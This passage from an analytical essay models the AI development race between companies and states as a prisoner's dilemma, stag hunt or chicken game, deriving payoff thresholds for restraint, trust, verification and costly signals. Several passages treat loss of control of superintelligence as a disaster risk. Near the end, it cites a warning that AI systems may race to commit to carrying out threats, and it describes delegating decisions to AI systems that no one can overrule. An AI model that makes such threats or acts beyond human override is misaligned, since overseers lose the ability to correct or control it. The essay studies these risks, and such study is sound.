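| c1 = 0.5, c2 = 0.75 | 7.5 | 6 | 6.25 | 3.5 | Deadlock |
| c1 = 1, c2 = 1.5 | 7 | 6 | 5.5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| c1 = 3, c2 = 4.5 | 5 | 6 | 2.5 | 1 | Stag hunt |

The danger has to be large enough for both developers to want mutual restraint, but small enough that both would still be tempted to race. Taken too far, the externality argument therefore implies deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because companies that bore almost none of the harm would have little reason to want a slower race. The public, which would bear the harm, might still want them to slow down, but a government would then have to impose restraint on companies that didn't want it. In a prisoner's dilemma, the government would be helping companies keep to an agreement they all wanted.

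### What would make a promise hold

If the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance will not produce restraint. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, work inside each AI company and check that it keeps its safety commitments. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because they are backed by serious government penalties. In a prisoner's dilemma he is right, because verification matters only if an enforcer uses it to decide whom to punish.

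The penalty also has to be large enough. In the previous section's prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 7, 6, 4.5 and 3, a penalty of more than 1 for racing makes restraint the best reply to restraint. A penalty of more than 1.5 makes restraint the best reply to racing as well. A penalty between 1 and 1.5 turns the game into a stag hunt, in which each developer still has to trust the other to show restraint. If the enforcer catches only half of those who race, the penalty has to be twice as large.

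A government can impose such penalties on companies, but the United States and China would have to punish each other unless other countries threatened sanctions. Each could punish a breach by racing too, but only if the two countries choose whether to race more than once.

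## The case that developers face a stag hunt

Developers face a prisoner's dilemma only if each does better by racing when its rival holds back, and several writers doubt that this is so. They argue that if a developer may lose control of a very powerful AI system it builds, it does better to hold back when its rival does. Two developers who both believed this would be in a stag hunt, and could keep an agreement without an enforcer.

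### How likely losing control has to be

In the 2026 LessWrong essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Vaughn Papenhausen, who teaches philosophy, worked out how large the risk of losing control of the AI has to be for the race to be a stag hunt. Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence. Winning the race and keeping control of the AI is worth W. Losing to a rival that keeps control is worth L, which is negative. With probability p, the builder loses control and both sides suffer a disaster worth D, also negative. If neither side builds, nothing changes and both get 0.

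A side that builds alone gets W with probability 1 − p and D with probability p, so:

T = (1 − p)W + pD

Mutual restraint gives R = 0. Restraint is the best reply to restraint if R is greater than T, which means that p|D| must be greater than (1 − p)W, where |D| is the size of the disaster without its minus sign. Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > W / (W + |D|)

If disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent.

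For the other two payoffs, Papenhausen assumes that the sides have an even chance of winning if both build, and that losing is as bad as winning is good, so L = −W. In a race, the expected gain from winning and the expected loss from losing then cancel out, which leaves P = pD. A side that holds back while the other builds expects S = (1 − p)L + pD. This is lower than P unless p is 1, so each side would rather race than let the other build alone. The following table uses W = 10 and D = −90.

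| Chance of losing control | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20 percent | −10 | 0 | −18 | −26 | Stag hunt |

The threshold between a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma depends on T and R, the payoffs a side gets when its rival holds back. L affects only P and S, the payoffs a side gets when its rival builds. So the fear of losing, however strong, cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make a developer much less willing to hold back and trust its rival to do the same.

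The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued online that nuclear deterrence has no counterpart in AI because making an AGI and "firing" it are the same action. Ash thought the logic of deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". By the formula above, the threshold reaches 50 percent only if disaster is no worse than winning is good.

Papenhausen agrees that building nuclear weapons can be a prisoner's dilemma, but compares building superintelligence to using nuclear weapons. In the essay's example, each country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, though less strongly than if it had struck first. Both get 0 if neither strikes and −4 if both do. If only one strikes, it gets −2 and the other gets −5. Each country would therefore strike if it expected the other to, but not if it trusted the other to refrain.

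### Earlier versions of the argument

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, starts with an ordinary arms race and then makes it more dangerous. In the ordinary race, building weapons costs 1, and a side that builds alone takes the other's 10 units of wealth. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a side gets 9 if it builds alone, 0 if neither builds, −1 if both build and −10 if only the other builds. In what Grace calls the suicide race, everything is destroyed if anyone builds. A builder gets −11 and a side that held back gets −10, so neither has any reason to build.

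If the chance of destruction is 50 percent, the expected payoffs are halfway between those of the two games. Building alone is worth −1, mutual building −6 and holding back alone −10. Each side wants to do whatever the other does, which makes the game a stag hunt. With Grace's payoffs, the arms race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of destruction passes 45 percent, the same threshold that Papenhausen's formula gives for a W of 9 and a D of −11. Above 90 percent it becomes harmony. Grace made the numbers up for illustration and points out that human extinction would be far worse than ten times the cost of research. A more realistic figure would lower the threshold.

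Grace argues more broadly that people too often imagine coordination as a treaty that everyone has a reason to break. Almost nobody eats sand, for example, and this takes no treaty because people know it would be bad for them. If AI is dangerous enough to its builders, spreading good information might achieve much of what people expect from a treaty. Grace also lists valuable technologies that people have slowed down for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning. These examples show that restraint is fairly common, but most of these technologies offered no country the chance to dominate the others. They are therefore weaker evidence about restraint in AI, which might offer that chance.

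Grace even doubts that racing is always the best reply to racing. In one of her models, each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and half of each side's safety work also benefits the other. In one case she describes, misaligned AGI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom and the rival is racing as fast as it can. A side that puts everything into safety has no chance of winning, but this is still its best choice because it makes the rival's AGI safer. Grace doesn't put much trust in the model and uses it mainly to show how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

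One objection is that developers plainly are racing. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace replies that this doesn't show racing is in their interest. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions held by people who want the United States to race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage even over countries with nuclear weapons, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival.

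But a state that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have good reason to attack its rival's data centres before the rival finished the project. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not realise what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing and there would be no need to beat it. The project might stay secret, but its size makes that unlikely. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be too close to leave the United States any spare time for safety.

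Their argument about losing control has the same form. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it. Such an AI would probably give a decisive advantage only if it improved too quickly for rivals to keep up, and rapid improvement makes control harder. Even if the United States kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have a similar advantage over everyone else in the country, so winning the race might end American democracy.

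Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. Their point about war matters especially for T, the payoff for racing alone. A rival that is also racing may hope to win, but one that has held back can stop the leader only by interfering with its project. If so, a lone racer may be more likely to provoke an attack than two racers who are close together. This would raise c1, the expected cost of disaster with one racer, and make mutual restraint more likely to be self-enforcing. Rendall and colleagues, who cite the paper, add that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

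The argument is strongest for people who would race only to protect themselves. Katzke and Futerman assume that states want security, not dominance. In Papenhausen's terms, this makes W close to zero, which lowers the threshold. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would hold back if it put the chance of China building below 10 percent, because in the example winning is valuable only as a way to avoid those two outcomes. A government that also wanted to be ahead might build even then.

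Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a stag hunt differently. Their first revisions to the payoff table, described in the previous section, left racing alone and mutual restraint tied at 3. They then raise mutual restraint to 5 because they think cooperation brings benefits of its own. Rival states could develop safety techniques together, agree on mandatory tests and reduce the risk of war. These benefits would matter even to a state sure that it could align its AGI, because alignment would not rule out a preventive war, a small group misusing the AGI or people gradually handing power to AI systems.

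This last revision is questionable. Two developers who merely hold back at the same time do not get the benefits of working together. Some of the cooperation the two philosophers have in mind also includes enforcement, and if restraint is worth 5 only under an enforced treaty, the table cannot show that restraint needs no enforcer. But they may not need the revision. In their tables, the added danger of racing lowers only the payoff for mutual racing. If a lone racer can also lose control of its AGI, the payoff for racing alone should fall too, and any value below 3 would make the game a stag hunt without the revision.

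The payoffs in the three works differ in size but come in the same order. Only the order is supposed to matter in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table. (Katzke and Futerman's printed table fits their text only if the column player's payoff comes first.)

| | Mutual restraint (R) | Racing alone (T) | Mutual racing (P) | Restraining alone (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace, with a 50 percent chance of doom | 0 | −1 | −6 | −10 |
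| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. A state that races may persuade its rival that it has to race too.

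### Whose AI causes the disaster

The p in Papenhausen's threshold is the chance that a developer loses control when its rival is holding back. That developer is under less pressure to hurry, so p may be lower than the chance of losing control in a race. Suppose W is 10 and D is −90, as before, but a lone builder has a 5 percent chance of losing control and the winner of a race has a 20 percent chance. Racing alone is then worth 5, mutual restraint 0, restraining alone −14 and mutual racing −18, which makes the game chicken rather than a stag hunt. Supporters of the stag hunt model therefore have to show that building would be dangerous even for a developer with no close competitor, as Katzke and Futerman try to do.

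Papenhausen counts only the risk from the winner's AI, assuming that the first superintelligence could defeat or prevent any later one. If the loser's AI could also cause a disaster, the threshold would stay the same, because it concerns a side that builds alone. But holding back while a rival races would become more attractive, because one fewer AI could go wrong.

Let s be the chance that the loser's AI causes a disaster after the winner has kept control of its own. If the winner keeps control, a side that joins the race improves its expected payoff from −W to 0, but also adds a probability s of disaster. Holding back is therefore the best reply to racing if s|D| is greater than W, or:

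s > W / |D|

If disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, this is about 11 percent. Suppose the loser is as likely as the winner to lose control of its AI, and its losing control always leads to disaster, so s equals p. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if p is below 10 percent, a stag hunt between 10 and 11 percent, and harmony above that. If the loser's AI caused disaster only half the time when it escaped control, the stag hunt would extend from 10 to about 22 percent. Above those upper limits, each side would hold back even if it were sure the other would not, so dropping this assumption strengthens the case for restraint.

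### How good winning is, and how bad it is to wait

The case is weaker if winning is worth more than assumed. A commenter on Papenhausen's essay objects that the benefit of winning might match or exceed the harm of disaster. Disaster would kill everyone, but the winner might get to use the resources of the reachable universe to pursue its own values. An individual decision-maker might also hope that superintelligence would cure ageing. If W equals |D|, the threshold rises to 50 percent, and if W is three times |D|, it rises to 75 percent. Papenhausen replies that most government decision-makers don't take life extension into account, but accepts that the heads of AI companies might.

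Self-interest may not make people cautious either. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that taking a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It suggests that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take even larger risks.

A related problem is that a world in which nobody builds may not be worth 0. Call its value N. Restraint is then the best reply to restraint if:

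p > (W − N) / (W + |D|)

With W = 10 and D = −90, the threshold is 10 percent when N is 0. If N is −10, perhaps because people die of diseases that AI could have cured, the threshold rises to 20 percent. In that case, if p were below about 11 percent, both sides would prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, and the game would be deadlock. Someone who values the present world highly, and so gives N a positive value, would have a threshold below 10 percent.

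The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest case for a low N. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Counting only the interests of people who already exist, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For example, someone might expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and another 1,000 if it goes well. If only years of life count, building it now is better for them than never building it as long as the chance that it kills them immediately is below 96 percent.

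But that person would lose much less from a slower pace or a short pause than from never building AGI, and either might greatly reduce the risk. For many settings of his models, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. His argument therefore counts much more against a permanent ban than against a short pause that both sides observe.

### What each developer believes

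Each developer acts on its own estimate of the risk, so the game is a stag hunt only if both estimates are above the threshold. If only one developer's estimate is, that developer may still race because it expects the other to.

The essay *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that developers could stay in a prisoner's dilemma indefinitely if they believe there is a prize for racing alone, even if there isn't one. Overfishing also starts as a prisoner's dilemma, but fish stocks shrink as people overfish, which leaves less to gain by cheating. The damage is visible, and cooperating countries can punish cheaters in later seasons. In AI, a lead may instead grow over time, the contest may end after one round, and outsiders can hardly see whether a rival's safety work is failing.

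The essay accepts that the game would move towards a stag hunt if developers came to expect that they would lose control of their AI by racing, so it disagrees with Papenhausen mostly about what decision-makers believe. Papenhausen thinks most people with authority over AI already take the risk seriously enough, and notes that some heads of AI companies have put it at 10 percent or more. But a developer that puts the risk at 10 percent is above the threshold only if it also thinks disaster is more than 9 times as bad as winning is good.

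Two developers may also race when both are above the threshold. *Nuclear fallacy*, an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which the United States and China both understand that AGI is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. It gives this as a reason to expect each side to deploy an unfinished system before its rival can. But this fear is a defensive motive, which players in a stag hunt also have. If the two countries are in a stag hunt, each would stop once it was sure enough that the other had stopped.

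## How much trust a stag hunt requires

Two developers in a stag hunt may still race, because neither can be sure what the other will do. Each has to judge whether the chance that its rival will hold back is high enough to justify the risk of holding back too.

### The trust threshold

Suppose a developer thinks its rival will restrain with probability q. It can expect qR + (1 − q)S if it restrains and qT + (1 − q)P if it races. These are equal when q(R − T) = (1 − q)(P − S), so restraint is the best reply if the rival's chance of restraining is higher than:

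q = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

The trust threshold depends on two losses. R − T is what a developer loses by racing when its rival turns out to be restrained, and P − S is what it loses by restraining itself when its rival turns out to be racing. The larger P − S is compared with R − T, the more trust the developer needs.

The formulas in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* can supply the payoffs. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1, disaster −9 and mutual restraint 0. If the chance of losing control of the AI is 20 percent, racing alone is worth −1, mutual racing −1.8 and restraining alone −2.6. The threshold is 0.8/(1 + 0.8), or about 44 percent. The other rows of the table change one number at a time.

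| Chance of losing control | Payoff for losing | R − T | P − S | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | −1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 44 percent |
| 12 percent | −1 | 0.2 | 0.88 | 81 percent |
| 20 percent | −5 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 71 percent |

The game is already a stag hunt at 12 percent, but a developer still has to be about 81 percent sure that its rival will hold back before doing so itself. Just above 10 percent, the boundary with the prisoner's dilemma, it has to be almost certain. Two developers in a stag hunt near that boundary will therefore probably behave much like two in a prisoner's dilemma.

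When losing becomes five times as bad, as in the last row, the game remains a stag hunt, but the trust a developer needs rises from 44 to 71 percent. A government that dreads a rival's victory may therefore race even though it would gladly hold back if its rival did.

The three sets of stag hunt payoffs compared in the previous section also imply different thresholds: 80 percent for Grace's payoffs with a 50 percent chance of doom, 33 percent for Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's, and 11 percent for Katzke and Futerman's. The payoffs are mostly illustrative, but they show that two people can agree that developers are in a stag hunt and still reach opposite conclusions about whether the developers will restrain themselves.

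The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced risk dominance as a way to compare the two equilibria. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one a player would aim for if it thought its rival equally likely to show restraint or race. Mutual restraint is risk-dominant if the trust threshold is below 50 percent, and mutual racing is risk-dominant if it is above 50 percent. If the payoff for losing the race is −1, mutual restraint becomes risk-dominant when the chance of losing control passes about 18 percent. If the payoff is −5, that chance has to pass about 31 percent.

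People who cannot communicate tend to settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium, even when both would do better at the other one. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997), University of Manchester students played two such games for money, with a new partner in each of ten rounds. The first game had a trust threshold of 80 percent and the second 87.5 percent. Without communication, pairs reached the best outcome 2 percent of the time in the first game and 5.5 percent in the second.

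### How doubt feeds on itself

A developer needs to know what its rival will do, which is harder than knowing what its rival wants. Even a rival that prefers mutual restraint will race if it doubts the developer's intentions. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated this problem with the example of a homeowner who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may fear that the other will, or that the other is afraid of being shot.

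Arms make trust harder. In the security dilemma, which Jervis did much to develop, a state protects itself in ways that make other states less secure, and they respond in kind. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) gives the example of the years before 1914, when, according to the British foreign secretary Edward Grey, each side took the other's arms purchases as a sign of hostility and bought more arms itself. An AI developer that speeds up only because it fears being overtaken can alarm its rivals in the same way.

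Jervis thought such spirals happen partly because the people in them don't understand them. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that they can also happen between rational players. In their model, two governments each decide whether to build a new weapon. Both get 0 if neither builds. Building costs a government c, which only that government knows. A government that builds alone gains µ, and one that is unarmed against an armed rival loses d, which is larger than any possible c. A government whose c is below µ is committed: it builds regardless of what its rival does. All the others have the payoffs of a stag hunt.

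To see how a small doubt grows, suppose that µ is 0.1, d is 20 and c is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. Each government then has only a 1 percent chance of being committed. But a 1 percent chance of losing 20 is enough to make a government build if its own cost is below about 0.3, which raises the chance that each will build to 3 percent. Governments with slightly higher costs then have reason to build too, and the chance rises to 7, 15, 31, 62 and finally 100 percent. Both governments build, although each is 99 percent sure that the other would prefer that neither did.

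Whether a small chance of meeting a committed racer has this effect depends on how many governments are nearly committed. Baliga and Sjöström's condition is that F(c) × d must be at least c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the probability that a government's cost is below c. If 1 percent of governments were committed and the other 99 percent had a cost of 5, the condition would fail. The 99 percent would stay unarmed, because their expected loss from doing so would be 0.2 while building would cost them about 5, and the doubt would spread no further.

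The spiral also requires doubt on both sides. If both governments know one side's cost, and it is above about 0.3 in the example, that side will hold back despite the small risk. Its rival can work this out and will hold back too, unless it is committed. So a developer that could prove how dangerous it thinks racing is might stop the spiral without learning anything new about its rival.

For AI developers, c would include the expected harm from a disaster they might cause by racing. Their estimates of that harm vary widely, which probably makes a spiral more likely. But Baliga and Sjöström assume that the two governments' costs are independent, whereas AI developers see much of the same evidence about the danger. Baliga and Sjöström expect their result to hold even if some of the same factors affect both sides' costs, as long as the two sides still differ enough.

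### What a promise is worth

In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that a player's promise to hold back is no evidence that it will. A developer that intends to hold back wants the other to do the same, but so does one that intends to race, because racing alone pays better than mutual racing (T > P). Each developer therefore has reason to promise the other restraint, whatever it intends to do.

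Baliga and Sjöström found that talk can still work if committed governments are rare enough. Before choosing, each government announces that it is a dove or a hawk. These announcements can't simply separate peaceful governments from tougher ones, because a tough government would rather say "dove" than alarm its rival by admitting what it is.

In the arrangement that works, only the fairly tough governments, which have quite low costs of building but aren't committed to it, say "hawk". Peaceful and very tough governments both say "dove". When two governments say "hawk", both hold back, because each has revealed that it isn't committed to building. When one says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both build. When both say "dove", the peaceful ones hold back and the very tough ones build. The fairly tough governments accept more arms races in exchange for always knowing what their rival will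 do. If µ is small enough, nearly all governments are peaceful, so the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

But peaceful governments sometimes end up unarmed against a rival committed to arming, and no pattern of talk can prevent this without making an arms race certain. Baliga and Sjöström compare this rival, the "very tough" type, to Hitler, who agreed in 1935 to limit the German fleet to 35 percent of the size of the British one and did not intend to keep the agreement. Their result also shows only that talk can work, since the model is equally consistent with both governments ignoring each other and building weapons.

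Experiments on Aumann's objection have given mixed results. In some sessions, Clark and colleagues had players tell each other their intentions before choosing. In the first game, a player who chose the safe action got 800 points whatever the other did, so he had no reason to mislead his partner. When both players promised to aim for the best outcome, they reached it in 137 of 148 cases, or 93 percent. In the second game, a player who chose the safe action got 900 points if his partner trusted him and 700 if not. When both players made the promise in this game, they reached the best outcome in only 32 of 130 cases, or 25 percent. This supports Aumann, although the second game also had a slightly higher trust threshold, which may explain part of the difference.

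In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) found promises much more effective. He ran games of the second kind in Barcelona, with only one player in each pair sending a message, on paper. Pairs reached the best outcome 86 percent of the time with a message and 16 percent without one. The effect was about the same whether the trust threshold was 67, 83 or 88 percent. With the payoffs from Clark and colleagues' second game, pairs with a message still reached the best outcome 84 percent of the time, so the payoffs alone cannot explain why Clark's players broke so many promises. Perhaps messages from both sides are harder to interpret, or people take a promise on paper more seriously than one sent by computer.

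Two of Charness's other results are more directly relevant to AI. In a prisoner's dilemma, 79 percent of senders promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of them did. When the sender in a stag hunt had to choose an action before writing the message, pairs reached the best outcome only 38 percent of the time. The payoffs were the same as before, but the receiver now knew that the sender might be misrepresenting a decision already made. A developer that promises restraint after spending billions on data centres may face similar suspicion. It also has far more at stake than a student playing for about $10, so its rival has more reason to doubt the promise.

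### Costly signals

Cooperation in a stag hunt requires only reassurance, but reassurance usually takes actions as well as words. A developer can reassure its rival by taking a step it would not take if it were planning to race. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) shows that such costly signals are possible only if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd applied the theory to how the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev reassured the West at the end of the Cold War.

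In Kydd's model the players play two rounds, and each can use the first to learn about the other. A trustworthy player has the payoffs of a stag hunt, and an untrustworthy player has those of a prisoner's dilemma. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) illustrates the model with a trustworthy player who gets 2 for mutual restraint, 1 for racing alone, 0 for mutual racing and −1 for restraining alone. An untrustworthy player gets 2 for racing alone and 1 for mutual restraint, with the other payoffs unchanged. The stakes can be larger or smaller in the first round than in the second.

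Suppose each player thinks there is a one in three chance that the other is trustworthy. An untrustworthy player could show restraint in the first round to win its rival's trust, and then race in the second. This would give it a one in three chance of gaining 2, or 2/3 on average. But holding back in the first round lowers its payoff by 1 times that round's stakes, whatever its rival does. So it won't pretend if the first round is more than two-thirds as important as the second. A trustworthy player is willing to show restraint as long as the first round is less than twice as important as the second. Between those limits, restraint in the first round proves that a player is trustworthy.

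If the chance is only one in ten, the first round has to be between 20 and 25 percent as important as the second. A suitable first step therefore exists however little the two sides trust each other, but with less trust it has to be smaller and they have less room for error. AI developers could find it difficult to choose a step of the right size. An extra month of testing may be such a small sacrifice that even a developer planning to race would agree to it, while a developer that begins a long pause alone might lose its lead for good.

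Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, mostly undergraduates at Purdue University. As Kydd's theory predicts, trustworthy pairs cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. People were also right to take cooperative signals more seriously when the stakes were higher, because trustworthy players sent less than 60 percent of these signals at the lowest stakes but nearly 85 percent at the highest.

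But signals worked much less well than the theory implies. Even when each player had a two in three chance of being trustworthy, above the 50 percent trust threshold, trustworthy pairs cooperated in the second round at most 54 percent of the time. When the chance was one in three, 60 to 80 percent of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes. Some players were so pessimistic that they lowered their own expected earnings. In one high-trust condition, players who showed restraint in the first round could expect to earn $0.91, while those who didn't could expect only $0.65. Officials may reason more carefully than students, as Yoder and Haynes acknowledge, but two developers that both want restraint should probably not count on a single gesture to establish it.

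### What verification adds

Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish mistrust, which is uncertainty about what a rival wants or can do, from misperception, which is not seeing clearly what it has done. Costly signals mainly reduce mistrust, while verification, which means checking whether a rival is keeping to agreed limits, reduces misperception. Verification can also make restraint less risky, even if a developer learns nothing about its rival's motives.

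Suppose inspectors have a 50 percent chance of catching a developer that races, early enough for the other to start racing on equal terms. A developer that holds back while its rival races then has an even chance of getting P instead of S, and one that tries to race alone has an even chance of getting P instead of T. With the payoffs used at the start of this section and a 12 percent chance of losing control, this lowers the trust threshold from 81 to 41 percent. If inspectors had a 90 percent chance of catching a developer that races, the threshold would fall to about 8 percent. The warning has to come in time, because a developer that learns of a breach only after its rival has an unbeatable lead still gets S. Papenhausen calls verification and assurance "the hard part", even of a treaty that needs no enforcement.

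Inspectors can also make mistakes, and a false report of racing could start the race that the inspections were meant to prevent. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's models of repeated conflict, mistakes do the most harm when they are private, meaning that one side wrongly believes the other has attacked or cheated, and the other is unaware of that belief. The other side then sees the response as unprovoked aggression, and a single mistake can lead to permanent conflict between two sides that both wanted peace. Having inspectors report to both developers would therefore help, because each would know what the other had been told.

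## The case that developers play chicken

Developers are playing chicken rather than a stag hunt if racing alone is safe enough to be tempting, but a second racer would make disaster so likely that falling behind is better than racing too.

The earlier chicken table gives a developer 7 for racing alone (T), 6 for mutual restraint (R), 3 for restraining alone (S) and 2 for mutual racing (P). These payoffs are based on an expected loss from disaster of 1 with one racer and 4 with two. If each developer would lose 20 in a disaster, this means a 5 percent chance of disaster with one racer and a 20 percent chance with two.

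### Why a second racer might be so dangerous

One reason is that close rivals risk losing the lead if they stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much AI safety research develops ways to tell whether a system is dangerous. They see little value in such a warning if the developer cannot act on it. They are writing about races in general, but the point matters most when two developers are level. A developer whose rival is holding back can delay a system that fails its tests and still be ahead. If the rival is racing, the developer might lose the lead by delaying, so it has more reason to ignore the warning.

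Two racing states might also be more likely to go to war. The two philosophers describe several ways AI could upset nuclear deterrence, such as by helping a state find its opponent's nuclear weapons or leaving leaders less time to decide whether an attack is real. A race would give governments less time to negotiate limits or calm a crisis. Each racing state might be gaining these abilities while fearing that the other already had them. But it is unclear how much of this danger the second racer adds, since a lone racer could also provoke a war, as the discussion of *The Manhattan Trap* showed.

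The main objection is that one uncontrolled AI system may be enough for a disaster. A developer that gives way would then still be exposed to its rival's mistakes, so it would give up its chance of winning for very little extra safety. Even someone who thinks human extinction would be much worse than a rival's dominance has reason to give way only if doing so makes extinction less likely.

Whether the game is chicken depends heavily on how dangerous a lone racer is. Suppose its chance of disaster is 12 percent instead of 5, while the chance with two racers stays at 20 percent. Racing alone is then worth 5.6, less than the 6 from mutual restraint, and restraining alone is worth 1.6, less than the 2 from mutual racing. The game is now a stag hunt. To believe that developers are playing chicken, someone has to be fairly optimistic about one developer racing and very pessimistic about two. That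 view is reasonable for someone who mostly worries about war or about companies cutting corners under pressure, but it is hard to hold for someone who thinks that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence.

### Who gives way

Chicken has two equilibria in which one developer races and the other yields. Mutual restraint is unstable, because each developer could gain 1 by racing while the other held back.

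An enforcer would need a smaller penalty here than in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. Restraint is already the best reply to racing, so the penalty only has to outweigh the gain of 1 from racing while the other developer holds back. Any penalty above 1 makes restraint dominant and turns the game into harmony, whereas the prisoner's dilemma required a penalty above 1.5.

Without an enforcer, the developers have to settle who yields, and the payoffs are the same for both. A lead may settle it, though not necessarily in the leader's favour. If they cannot settle it, there is a third equilibrium, in which each races at random half the time, so both race in a quarter of plays. When B does this, A expects 4.5 from restraint (the average of 6 and 3) and 4.5 from racing (the average of 7 and 2), so A has no reason to prefer either action. The same is true for B.

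They would do better to toss a coin and let the winner race. Each would then have an expected payoff of 5, and the loser would have no reason to break the deal, since racing anyway would give it 2 instead of 3. Real developers are unlikely to choose at random or to accept a coin toss for such a prize. The mixed equilibrium is perhaps more useful as a description of two developers who each think the other is about as likely to race as not.

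In this equilibrium, each developer races with probability:

(T − R) / ((T − R) + (S − P))

If mutual racing were worth −7 instead of 2, the chance that each side races would fall from one half to 1 in 11, and both would race less than 1 percent of the time. The prospect of a worse disaster makes each side more careful, which is also the hope behind nuclear deterrence.

### The advantage of being unable to stop

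If A could convince B that A was going to race no matter what, B would hold back and A would get 7. In the driving version of the game, a driver can do this by throwing the steering wheel out of the window in plain view of the other driver. But the other driver can do the same, and if both do it at once, they crash.

The Effective Altruism Foundation agenda calls this a commitment race. It warns that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, may hurry to commit to carrying out threats before anyone else does. The decision whether to commit is also a game of chicken, since a developer's payoff is 7 if only it commits, 3 if only its rival does and 2 if both do. More openness might help, because a country that watches its rival closely can spot a dangerous commitment while the rival is still preparing it. But it might also hurt by encouraging commitments, since a country has little reason to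 make one that its rival can't see.

One way an AI developer could try to commit itself to racing is to spend so heavily on data centres that stopping would bankrupt it. The spending commits the developer if it leaves debts or contracts that the developer can meet only by carrying on, so that holding back is worth less to it than mutual racing. Money already spent is not a commitment in itself, because it is gone whether the developer races or not.

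Governments can make public pledges. The American AI Action Plan of 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. A president who has made such a promise would suffer politically for slowing down. But leaders break promises and can often redefine winning, so a rival may not take the pledge as proof that they will never yield.

Delegating decisions would bind a developer more tightly. A state might give AI systems or an automatic procedure the authority to speed up development, or to respond to interference, without asking anyone. If the state could not overrule them, its rival would gain nothing by waiting for it to back down. But the state would also be unable to back down if its rival had done the same, or if the procedure reacted to a false alarm.

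### The threat that leaves something to chance

Most threats commit a side less completely than throwing away the steering wheel does in a game of chicken. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) explained how a side can use the threat of a disaster that nobody would choose to bring about.

Suppose B is racing while A holds back, and A threatens to race too unless B stops. If B believed the threat, it would stop, because it gets 6 from mutual restraint and only 2 from mutual racing. But B has reason to doubt the threat, because if B kept racing, A would get 3 for holding back and only 2 for racing, so A would hold back.

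A could bind itself in advance, but then it would have to race even if something went wrong, for example if it had misjudged what B wants or B had bound itself first. Schelling's solution is to threaten a risk of mutual racing instead of a certainty. If B faces a probability r of mutual racing when it carries on, its expected payoff is 7(1 − r) + 2r, or 7 − 5r, which is less than 6 if r is above 20 percent. The risk would have to be higher, above 80 percent, to make B hold back while A raced, because that outcome is worth only 3 to B.

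A threat that is too dangerous to make outright can be worth making if it carries only a small risk of disaster. Suppose mutual racing is worth −18, and there is a 20 percent chance that B will refuse whatever A threatens. If A commits itself to racing, it expects 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (−18), or 1.2, which is less than the 3 it would get by making no threat. But when the disaster is this bad, B will give way to any risk above 4 percent, unless it is set on refusing. If A threatens a 5 percent risk of mutual racing, it expects about 5.2.

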